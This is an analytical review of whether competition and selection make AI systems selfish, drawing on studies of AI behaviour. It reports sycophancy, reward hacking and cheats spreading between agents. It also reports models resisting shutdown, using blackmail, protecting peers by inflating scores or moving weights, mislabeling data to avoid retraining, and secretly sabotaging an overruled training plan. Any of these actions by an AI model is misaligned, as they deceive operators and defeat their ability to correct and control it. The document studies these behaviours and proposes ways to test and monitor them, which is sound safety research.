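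OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. A small group of users then tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

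Training made the model more flattering, trial users preferred it to the existing version, and managers chose to release it despite some testers' doubts. The users' preference acted as what Darwin called unconscious selection.

Whether the flattery was selfish depends on the time span. Over four days, it helped the new version spread and was bad for its users, but over a month it reduced the version's fitness because OpenAI withdrew the version in response.

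The quick withdrawal is what Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder. But this flattery was easy to notice, and a milder form that pleased users and went undetected in every test would probably have survived. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such faults, even when user trials go well. In OpenAI's account, the pressure came from users' approval, not a rival's product, so the episode is better evidence about what users reward than about competition between companies.

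### How much flattery users want

Later experiments have tested whether users generally prefer flattering models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering answers about 9 per cent higher than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

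Other results suggest that there is a limit to how much flattery people want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with flattering versions and an "objective" one that stayed more accurate when users pushed back. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

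In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Some discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot and others with one told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

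These findings fit what biologists call stabilising selection, which favours a middle value of a trait over both extremes. The middle value here is some way from neutral, since even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already wanted to do. The more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Users may therefore stop models from becoming ever more flattering but still penalise a model that disagrees with them when it should. In the coevolution model, such penalties lower r, the accuracy of human help. But ratings after a short conversation may differ from what people will pay for over a year.

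Moderate flattery may not do much harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It also brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, though more sycophancy weakened this effect. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push them further apart. Users seem to be better off with the ordinary chatbot than with none, so its flattery would be part of a mutually beneficial exchange. But they may be worse off than they would be with an equally capable, more candid chatbot, and by that comparison the flattery could count as selfish.

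### The case that competition rewards good conduct

The policy writer Rinehart, whom Boudry cites, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that pressure to release new models has produced better alignment tools. Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through long, realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage. A separate model then scores the results. During 2025, misalignment scores fell substantially at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. Elon Musk's company xAI was the exception.

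These scores are good evidence that developers act against misconduct they can measure. They mainly reflect training and design. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the score "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that developers can change a model step by step to improve its score. But the score may then improve more than the model's conduct does, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail tests.

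It is less clear that competition caused the improvement. xAI sells to much the same customers as its rivals, so competition alone can't explain why only the rivals improved. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts part of Rinehart's argument, that customers complain about unreliable models and that once one company finds a remedy, its rivals have to follow. But the post warns against depending on this for safety, since customers can't complain about a fault they haven't noticed. Rinehart concedes that the trend may not continue in much more capable models.

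### Cheating rates across models

An outside test gives a more independent comparison. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior developers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faced 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

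| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models seem to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, although with so few scenarios the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be from about 1 to 8 per cent. Google's newer models also did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash belongs to a cheaper line, so the comparison is not strictly between a model and its successor.

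Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results harder to dismiss than scores on a company's own tests. It says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Any such test may miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the cheating rates it finds as minimums.

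A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. On a test of resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers, the ranking of companies was very different, and Google's newest models were among the best. One of them, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 18.6 per cent for cheating but 30.7 per cent for "dark patterns", tricks that manipulate users. It would therefore be a mistake to treat safety as a single trait that competition raises or lowers.

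The tracker measures variation between models. That variation would be evidence of selection only if customers then moved towards the models that cheat less, or more. Hamilton's scheme classifies behaviour by its effects, so cheating is selfish if an agent gains users by taking credit for work it hasn't done. If customers catch the agent and leave, the cheating is spiteful, because it lowers the agent's fitness as well as harming the customers.

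### Cheating that agents copy from one another

Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more often in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated if told that any work passing the visible tests would count. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

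Agents also carried the habit over to new work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. At that rate, a cheat seen by three new agents would pass to 1.3 of them on average, enough to keep it spreading.

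This is horizontal inheritance, and it requires no change to any model's weights. It also involves a form of selection, since agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Boudry says a Darwinian account of deception would require deceptiveness to be heritable and to help agents outcompete honest ones over many generations. Vaid's experiments meet part of that standard, but the cheats multiplied rather than the agents. A cheat is selfish in the sense that a gene is, because it can spread whatever the agents' goals are. It should also be easier to remove than a trait in the weights, because whoever runs the team can delete the record. If they only mark the cheat as rejected, other agents can still copy it.

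Agents have also shared such methods outside planned experiments. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents hacked Hugging Face during this test, as OpenAI later confirmed.

### Whether competition erodes safety

Hendrycks is right that the pursuit of approval can make AI less honest. Audiences rewarded models whose messages contained more false claims, and users approved an update that its developer soon judged unsafe to keep. But his general claim that competition erodes safety doesn't fit the differences between companies. OpenAI and xAI compete in the same market, yet the cheating rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's agents and 50.9 per cent for xAI's. Developers evidently still have a good deal of freedom under competition.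 Success also doesn't seem to require agents that cheat, since OpenAI's ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, though it has many other advantages.

The effect of competition probably depends on who suffers from a fault and whether they notice. A company that buys a coding agent loses money when the agent fakes its results, so it has a reason to switch to another. A user who enjoys an AI's flattery may never realise that its advice was poor. A seller whose agent misleads shoppers may profit at their expense. Competition should therefore reduce faults that paying customers can see and dislike, but it may increase faults that please them or harm somebody else.

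None of these studies follows competing lineages for long enough to show selfish models displacing unselfish ones. The Hugging Face trees record which models descend from which, but not how they behave. El and Zou measured behavior but didn't let one model replace another, and Gray Swan doesn't track which models customers keep. For now, there is only weak evidence that competition is making AI steadily more selfish, or that competition, rather than the choices of particular developers, is making it safer.

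## Tests of selfish and altruistic behaviour in current models

Researchers use games, questionnaires and staged emergencies to test what a model does when helping somebody would lower its score or get it shut down. Market studies can show which models people keep, but not how a model behaves in these situations.

### Economic games

Economists measure generosity with simple games. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so the first player gains no money by giving any away. In a public-goods game, players choose how much to put into a pot, which grows before they share it equally. Suppose there are four players and the pot doubles. A player who puts in 10 coins gets 5 back, and the other three get 5 each. The contributor has lost 5 coins, although the group as a whole has gained 10.

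A language model can play either game, but its score doesn't normally affect how widely people copy it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used scores to select which agents survived. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, the experimenters paired agents at random and asked one of each pair, the donor, how much it would give the other, which received twice that amount. Donors became recipients in the next round. The higher-scoring half then survived, and the new agents that replaced the rest received strategies from the previous generation.

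Suppose every agent gives away half of what it holds, and each gift doubles in value for the recipient. A first-round donor gives 5 units and keeps 5. Its next partner has 20 units, having just received a gift, and gives away 10, so the first agent ends up with 25. If it had given nothing in the first round, it would have 30. Giving nothing therefore leaves an agent better off unless later donors give it less as a result, which they could do here because they saw information about each recipient's reputation. This is indirect reciprocity with a benefit (b) twice the cost (c), so helping should leave an agent better off if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation is more than one half.

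An agent that receives in the final round never has to give anything back, so selecting agents by their scores in a single game would partly select for luck. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran the game twice in each generation, so that every agent received in the final round once, and averaged the scores.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with much higher average scores than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. All three models are now old, but the comparison shows that different models can cooperate to different degrees under the same rules.

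Survival depended on units, so the game measures effects on something like fitness. In Hamilton's scheme, agents that gave units and got more back were showing mutual benefit, not altruism. The game can't reveal an agent's ultimate motive, because the prompt told every agent to finish with as many units as possible. Stingy agents were following that instruction, and generous ones may have been following it too, by planning further ahead. Selection acted on strategies written as text and didn't change the models' weights.

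### What models say about their own altruism

Models' self-ratings tend to overstate how altruistically they behave. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their choices. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5 per cent altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of them overrated themselves. Mistral Large had one of the largest gaps, with a score of 73 per cent for behaviour and a self-rating 19 points higher. The gap averaged 8.2 points for the seven OpenAI models, but the differences between developers were small enough to be due to chance.

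A third test measured how strongly each model associated altruism with positive ideas, and the scores were even higher. The study suggests that training may reward models for expressing kind values but not for acting on them, or that models tend to agree with any flattering description of themselves.

The size of the gap should not be taken too literally, because a self-rating and a share of choices are different kinds of percentage, and harder choices would have produced a wider gap. The gap also doesn't prove dishonesty, since a model may predict its own behaviour badly, as people often do. The result is mainly a reason not to use a model's self-description as evidence of its motives. It has no bearing on evolutionary selfishness, because none of the choices affected how many copies of the model were made.

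### Blackmail and shutdown

Boudry and Friederich's definition of selfishness requires survival to be an unconditional goal. Tests of self-preservation come closest to measuring this. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when this was necessary to pursue their goals. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, according to *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*.

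The model threatened in these scenarios also had a job to do, so it had a reason to resist even if it didn't care about surviving for its own sake. Google DeepMind later tried to separate these two motives. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the company's researchers traced the earlier results largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the assigned goal. Without such language, sabotage and scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared. They added that companies almost never use such language in their own prompts.

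This is good evidence against an unconditional survival drive in those models. A model with such a drive would have had the same reason to resist under either prompt. But users may stress a goal in other ways, and an agent weeks into a project might treat the goal as important without anyone saying so.

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, used a simpler test. They gave models a series of questions and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions. They concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems and can be hard to eliminate.

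*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets the same data differently, treating most of the results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes three claims: (1) some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, (2) some future systems will, and (3) future systems will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiment supports the first claim and makes the second more plausible, but a model that bypasses a shutdown script to finish its questions is weak evidence for the third.

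Like the tax agent, such a model may have been acting only to finish its task, since some questions were still unanswered when the shutdown came. To test whether a model tries to survive even when it has no task left, researchers would have to give it the same warning after its last question.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers at two University of California campuses tested whether eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect one another (Potter et al., 2026, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*). At a fictional company, one model had to evaluate another or manage the files containing the other's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The prompt contained no instruction to prevent this, but documents or memories described how well the two models had worked together.

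All eight models sometimes protected a peer model by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown process or moving its weights to safety. Some behaved better when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protested openly. It refused to carry out tasks that would shut a peer down, calling them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

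Models protected peers more if the two had cooperated well, which looks like reciprocity. But they also gave some protection to peers they recognised as uncooperative, which tit-for-tat would not do. Most models also protected themselves more when a peer existed. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a peer present and 1 per cent without one. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash gave the peer's loss of a partner as a reason to avoid its own shutdown. By that reasoning, it would be protecting itself for its peer's sake.

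#### Loyalty to AI or reluctance to harm

The researchers suggested several explanations, including a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The difference matters for Hendrycks's forecast that kin selection will make AIs favour one another over people.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human was not protected significantly more or less than the AI. The replication generally used about 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, so it could have missed small differences. With 50 runs on each side, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. A strong loyalty to AI should still have shown up, so the result fits a general reluctance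 to harm others better than solidarity among machines.

The replication confirmed that better relationships led to more protection, but its rates did not always match the original ones. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 points of the published figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

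A model that inflates a colleague's score helps the colleague and deceives its operator. It is a psychological altruist if it does this for the colleague's sake, although that motive may not help a company that needs an honest evaluation. It might be selfish by Hendrycks's definition if inflating the score kept similar systems running. The experiments can't show how this behaviour affects fitness, because the shutdowns were simulated and nobody counted later copies.

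### Labels that influence later models

A model can also preserve something of itself by protecting its successors. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved political surveillance. The models had to judge only whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

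In the standard version, the researchers told the models in the prompt that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train that behaviour out of later models. In a reversed version, the developers would use the transcripts labelled "compliant" instead. The researchers also tried a stricter definition of compliance, and an option to decline. The table shows how often two Claude models gave the wrong label.

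| Version of the task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Consequence reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have affected the labels. The written reasoning also suggested this. In one case, Opus 4.8 described a truthful label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did". In other runs, the only objection was that the label would discourage an AI from refusing harmful requests.

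If such a label worked, later models would keep one of Claude's dispositions, contrary to the developer's stated plan. The model would be altering the Price equation's transmission term, which developers normally control. Hendrycks could call this selfish, because it spreads the model's own information while reducing people's control. Yet much of the reasoning was about harm to dissidents and other AIs, so the psychological motive may have been altruistic.

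Where the study reports figures for other companies' models, they gave wrong labels in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of standard trials. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these rates, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Transcripts about values that GPT or Gemini models tend to defend might have produced a different order. They also point out that the models could legitimately have refused the task, and many did so once the definition was stricter.

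In a longer scenario from the same study, a fictional team at an AI company planned to train away a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent assisting the team had objected on welfare grounds, and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the plan in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Many of those ten still overrode the team openly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

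### Whether a model is playing a part

Boudry mainly objects to such tests because a model may only be continuing the story it has been given. This fits Krier's doubt that a single AI system has goals coherent enough to make it one agent.

In an example from Anthropic, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained only to predict text, completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it didn't need to share that ambition.

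*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that a contrived test can still prove that dangerous behaviour is possible under specific conditions, and that models from every major provider behaved similarly. This is a fair defence of the tests as warnings, since an agent with access to email could do real damage while playing a villain. But if the behaviour depends on dramatic cues, how often it occurs in a staged test is a poor estimate of how often it would occur in an ordinary office.

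Researchers have tried to answer the objection that models are only imitating dramatic scenes by changing the framing of the tests. If Claude were only imitating such scenes, its answers should not have changed so consistently when the consequence of a label changed. This suggests that something in the system was tracking an outcome and acting to bring it about. It doesn't fully refute the objection, because a model playing a character well would also act on that character's goals, and the name a scenario gave Claude affected how often it misbehaved in the blackmail tests.

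Researchers can also make the setting more realistic, or check whether a model suspects a test. Potter's team repeated some trials with software that companies use to run AI agents, although the situation was still made up. Gemini 3.1 Pro often saved the peer's weights in these trials too. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

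Evidence from inside the network would be more direct than behavioural tests. Researchers could look for signs that a model represents its situation as fiction, or that the same internal goal is active across different scenarios. The replication of the peer study measured only behaviour and calls for this kind of work to find what causes it.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many claims about models' motives rely on the reasoning they write before acting. In the replication, Kimi K2.5 both acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99 per cent of its transcripts with misconduct. Such passages may not reveal a model's motives, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does in the same way.

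*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's safety report. The model came from a small training run that was not part of any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

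If the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 over the same number of tasks at the end, the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459. Somebody who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have thought the model was improving. The penalty probably caused the change, because in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout.

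Training penalised mentions of shortcuts, so they became rarer, which could happen without any wish to deceive. For the same reason, a model that never writes about its own survival may still act to protect it, and a model that writes kindly about users may not be acting for their sake. Written reasoning can still suggest motives to test, but in the labelling study, the stronger evidence came from reversing the consequence and seeing the labels change.

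### Dispositions and their origins

None of these experiments shows a stable drive for self-preservation, which should persist when the wording, role and occasion change. Blackmail and sabotage nearly disappeared when Google DeepMind removed the emphasis on goals, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever blocked its own shutdown unless a peer was present.

A model can behave in opposite ways in the same scenario, so individual transcripts can support opposite conclusions about it. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 work for a fictional founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In 13 of 20 runs, the model altered company records in ways that could conceal the evidence. In another run, it went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors.

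The evidence is better for some narrower tendencies. Several Claude models changed labels in the same direction to protect behaviour they approved of, and five models from different developers favoured peers they had cooperated with. Both tendencies concern other agents or values, and neither requires a model to put its own survival first. They may weaken in later models. Among the five sizes of Qwen 3.5 in the replication, larger models generally protected peers less, though not with every increase in size.

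These studies do not show that selection produced the tendencies, because none of them tracked which models left more copies or descendants. The donor game did involve selection, but the experimenters wrote the selection rule, and it acted on strategies that agents passed on as text. The limited evidence on where the tendencies came from points to training. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most safety-related traits in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models.

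The replication also measured peer protection at three stages of training for OLMo 3, a small open model. The combined rate of four kinds of misconduct barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and then 15.1 per cent). However, the rate of saving a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer who tested only whether the model saved a peer's weights would have thought that training had removed most of the problem.

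Developers' own testing could become a source of selection. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, describes a company running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and adjusting the training until a snapshot passes most of them. Any released model will then do well on those tests, whether it behaves well in general or only in situations like the tests. If both kinds of snapshot pass, this process gives the company no reason to prefer the one that behaves well in general.

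## What evidence would test the forecasts

To test the forecasts, researchers need predictions that could turn out to be wrong and that each side accepts before anyone collects the data. If a company adjusts a model until it passes the company's own tests, passing is weak evidence about whether competition favours selfish AI. The thresholds below are examples. The forecasters might prefer others, but they would have to choose them in advance.

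| Forecast | Trait | Population | Time span | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition breeds selfishness (Hendrycks) | Deceiving people in ways that win business | Commercial agents from at least five developers, and their successors | Two years | Versions that deceive more gain customers faster than equally capable versions at the same price, and later versions deceive more | Deceptive versions gain customers no faster, or later versions deceive no more |
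| Human selection keeps AI docile (Boudry and Friederich) | Obstructing attempts to stop or retrain the model | Models that people approve before release and can withdraw | Five generations of models | Obstruction stays level or falls on private tests as models become more capable | Obstruction rises at most companies |
| Partial control selects for escape (Müller and colleagues) | Surviving a scan that deletes most copies | Self-copying agents in a sealed network | 50 rounds of copying | Evasion spreads further than in populations that lose as many copies at random | Evasion spreads no further than under random deletion |

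The time spans are short because evolutionary forecasts in biology have been most accurate over short periods. Hendrycks's forecasts concern different traits from Boudry and Friederich's, so both could be correct. For example, agents might deceive customers more often while becoming easier to switch off.

Boudry and Friederich accept that breeders can produce fighting dogs, so a deadly military AI would not refute their forecast, which covers only products whose developers want docility. To test the forecast, somebody would have to list those products at the start. Otherwise, anyone defending it could dismiss each failure by claiming that the developers hadn't wanted a docile product.

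### Descent, resemblance and copying

To show that selection changed a trait, researchers need to know which models came from which, how closely derived models resemble their parents in that trait, and how much more some variants get copied than others.

Hugging Face has the best public records of which AI models descend from which, but developers themselves fill in the tags that name a model's parent. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. Creation dates are accurate only from March 2022, because the site gave every older model that date. Some developers merge several models into one, so the family tree becomes a network.

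Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance from descriptions of the models. To find out whether honesty is heritable, researchers would have to give the same private test to parent models and the versions derived from them.

Copying rates depend on what counts as a copy. In the Hugging Face study, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most models derived from it. Downloads are a reasonable measure of influence today, but the number of descendants matters more for later generations, because a popular model passes no traits to later models if nobody builds on it or imitates it.

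Researchers also need data on the variants that developers discarded. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of an agent and releases one that lies in 4 per cent of tests. If the other 99 lied in about 10 per cent, the company selected an unusually honest version. If the others also lied in about 4 per cent, training produced the low rate and the choice of version hardly mattered. Outsiders see only the released version, so they can't tell which happened.

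### Predicting the next generation

Researchers can put these measurements into the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to forecast how a trait will change. For AI, S is the trait's average among the variants people keep minus its average among all variants.

Suppose researchers make 20 attempts to correct each variant of an agent and count how many it resists. The variants average 10, and the ones the company keeps as parents of the next generation average 8, so the selection differential, S, is 8 − 10 = −2. If heritability is 0.5, half of that difference carries over. The response to selection, R, is then 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the next generation should average 9.

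Researchers could estimate heritability from earlier generations. If parents whose scores differed by four points had offspring whose scores differed by two points on average, heritability was 0.5.

The equation fails when designers change the trait directly, because it assumes that only selection shifts the average. If the company also trains every new version to resist three fewer attempts, the next generation will average 6 instead of 9. If it trains every new version to a score of 3, regardless of the parent's score, heritability falls to zero and the equation predicts that the average will stay at 10, but it will be 3.

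If AIs start designing very different successors, as in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, heritability measured in this year's models might be useless for predicting next year's.

A control group can separate the effect of selection from that of retraining. The company would derive some new versions from its chosen variants and others from variants picked at random, then retrain them all in the same way. If all the variants average 10 before retraining, the chosen ones average 9, and retraining lowers every score by three points, the random group will average 7 and the selected group 6. The drop from 10 to 7 is due to retraining, and the one-point difference between the groups is due to selection.

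### Separating selection from other causes

An agent might resist shutdown for reasons other than selection. It might be imitating human stories, its training might have rewarded resistance, or, as instrumental convergence holds, it might need to keep running to finish its task. These explanations predict different results when researchers breed agents for many generations.

| Explanation for resistance | First generation | Researchers keep agents at random | Researchers keep the best sellers |
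|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rare | Stays rare | Spreads if it helps sales |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on the stories in the training text | Changes little | Changes little |
| Direct training | Appears once training rewards it | Grows with more such training | Grows by the same amount |
| Instrumental convergence | Appears when shutdown would interrupt a task | Grows only if agents become more capable | Grows only if agents become more capable |

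#### Replicated lineages in closed environments

One experiment could start with thirty identical populations of agents, all cut off from the internet. In ten populations, the researchers would keep the agents that earned the most from simulated customers. In another ten, they would keep those that did best on tests of honesty and obedience, and in the last ten, they would choose which agents to keep at random. Every population would have the same tasks and retraining.

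The random populations would show how much the trait changes without selection. If it shows no trend there, a rise in nine of the ten market populations would be strong evidence of selection, because nine or more would rise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues was a small experiment of this kind. Researchers could also save agents from every round, as Lenski's laboratory did with its populations, and restart from an earlier point to see whether the same trait evolved again.

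To test whether the resistance comes from imitating stories about dangerous machines, the team could repeat the experiment with starting models whose training text contained no such stories. If resistance disappeared and never returned, imitation would explain most of it. If resistance returned only in the market populations, that would indicate that selection can produce it without the stories.

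Instrumental convergence is harder to separate from selection, because a market that rewards capability will produce more capable agents, which may be better at resisting shutdown. The researchers should therefore compare equally capable agents from the market and random populations. They should also try to switch the agents off after the work is finished, when survival no longer helps with the task.

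A recent experiment suggests that the selection rule can affect an AI's behaviour within a few versions. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the company Weco AI had one agent repeatedly rewrite another, which did AI research, and judge each version by a hidden measure that the research agent could not manipulate. Over seven versions, the research agent's cheating fell from 63 to 34 per cent. The newsletter credits the hidden measure, but the agent might have cheated less for some other reason, so a proper test would need a parallel run with a visible measure.

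#### Models with and without market feedback

A sealed market leaves out real customers, courts and reputations. A company could include them by testing two versions of one model on its customers. It would retrain one version on customers' ratings and purchases, and the other on the judgments of paid checkers who verified each answer. It would then randomly assign each customer one of the versions, under the same name and at the same price.

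If a branch of a model trained on customer feedback deceived people more often than a branch trained without it, training on the feedback would have caused the difference. Selection would also favor deception if customers then kept using the more deceptive branch for longer. Both effects contributed to OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. Researchers need to measure them separately, since a company could stop training on ratings and still lose customers to a more flattering rival.

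### Recognising an evolving system

Regulators have a more immediate problem, which is to recognise when a system already in use could start to evolve. Rana and Singh proposed in July 2026 that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing safety checks. It would look for five properties that together make an evolutionary loop:

- **Replication:** the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
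- **Heredity:** changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist.
- **Variation:** it can produce new versions by rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, users' attention, sales or success at evading controls determine which versions continue.
- **Access:** it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an organisation's procedures.

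Heredity, variation and selection are close to Lewontin's conditions. The other two properties help determine whether evolution could continue without people. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one long run. A single agent that does this is only learning. It would start a lineage if it or someone else copied the revised versions and some versions left more copies than others.

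A checklist of evolutionary properties could leave out who controls them. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heredity, variation and selection, but people wrote its selection rule and can stop the system. An assessor would also have to check whether people could change or switch off each part of the evolutionary process.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. These records would cover kinds of inheritance that Hugging Face's tags miss, such as a cheat that passes from one agent to another through a shared memory. Testing the evolutionary forecasts would also require records of discarded variants and the number of copies each variant left, neither of which Rana and Singh list.

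Release would depend on a set of thresholds. Agents could not obtain cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would run inside a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. An independent system would log risky uses of tools. Developers would also decide on shutdown tests in advance and check that agents still accepted correction in unfamiliar conditions.

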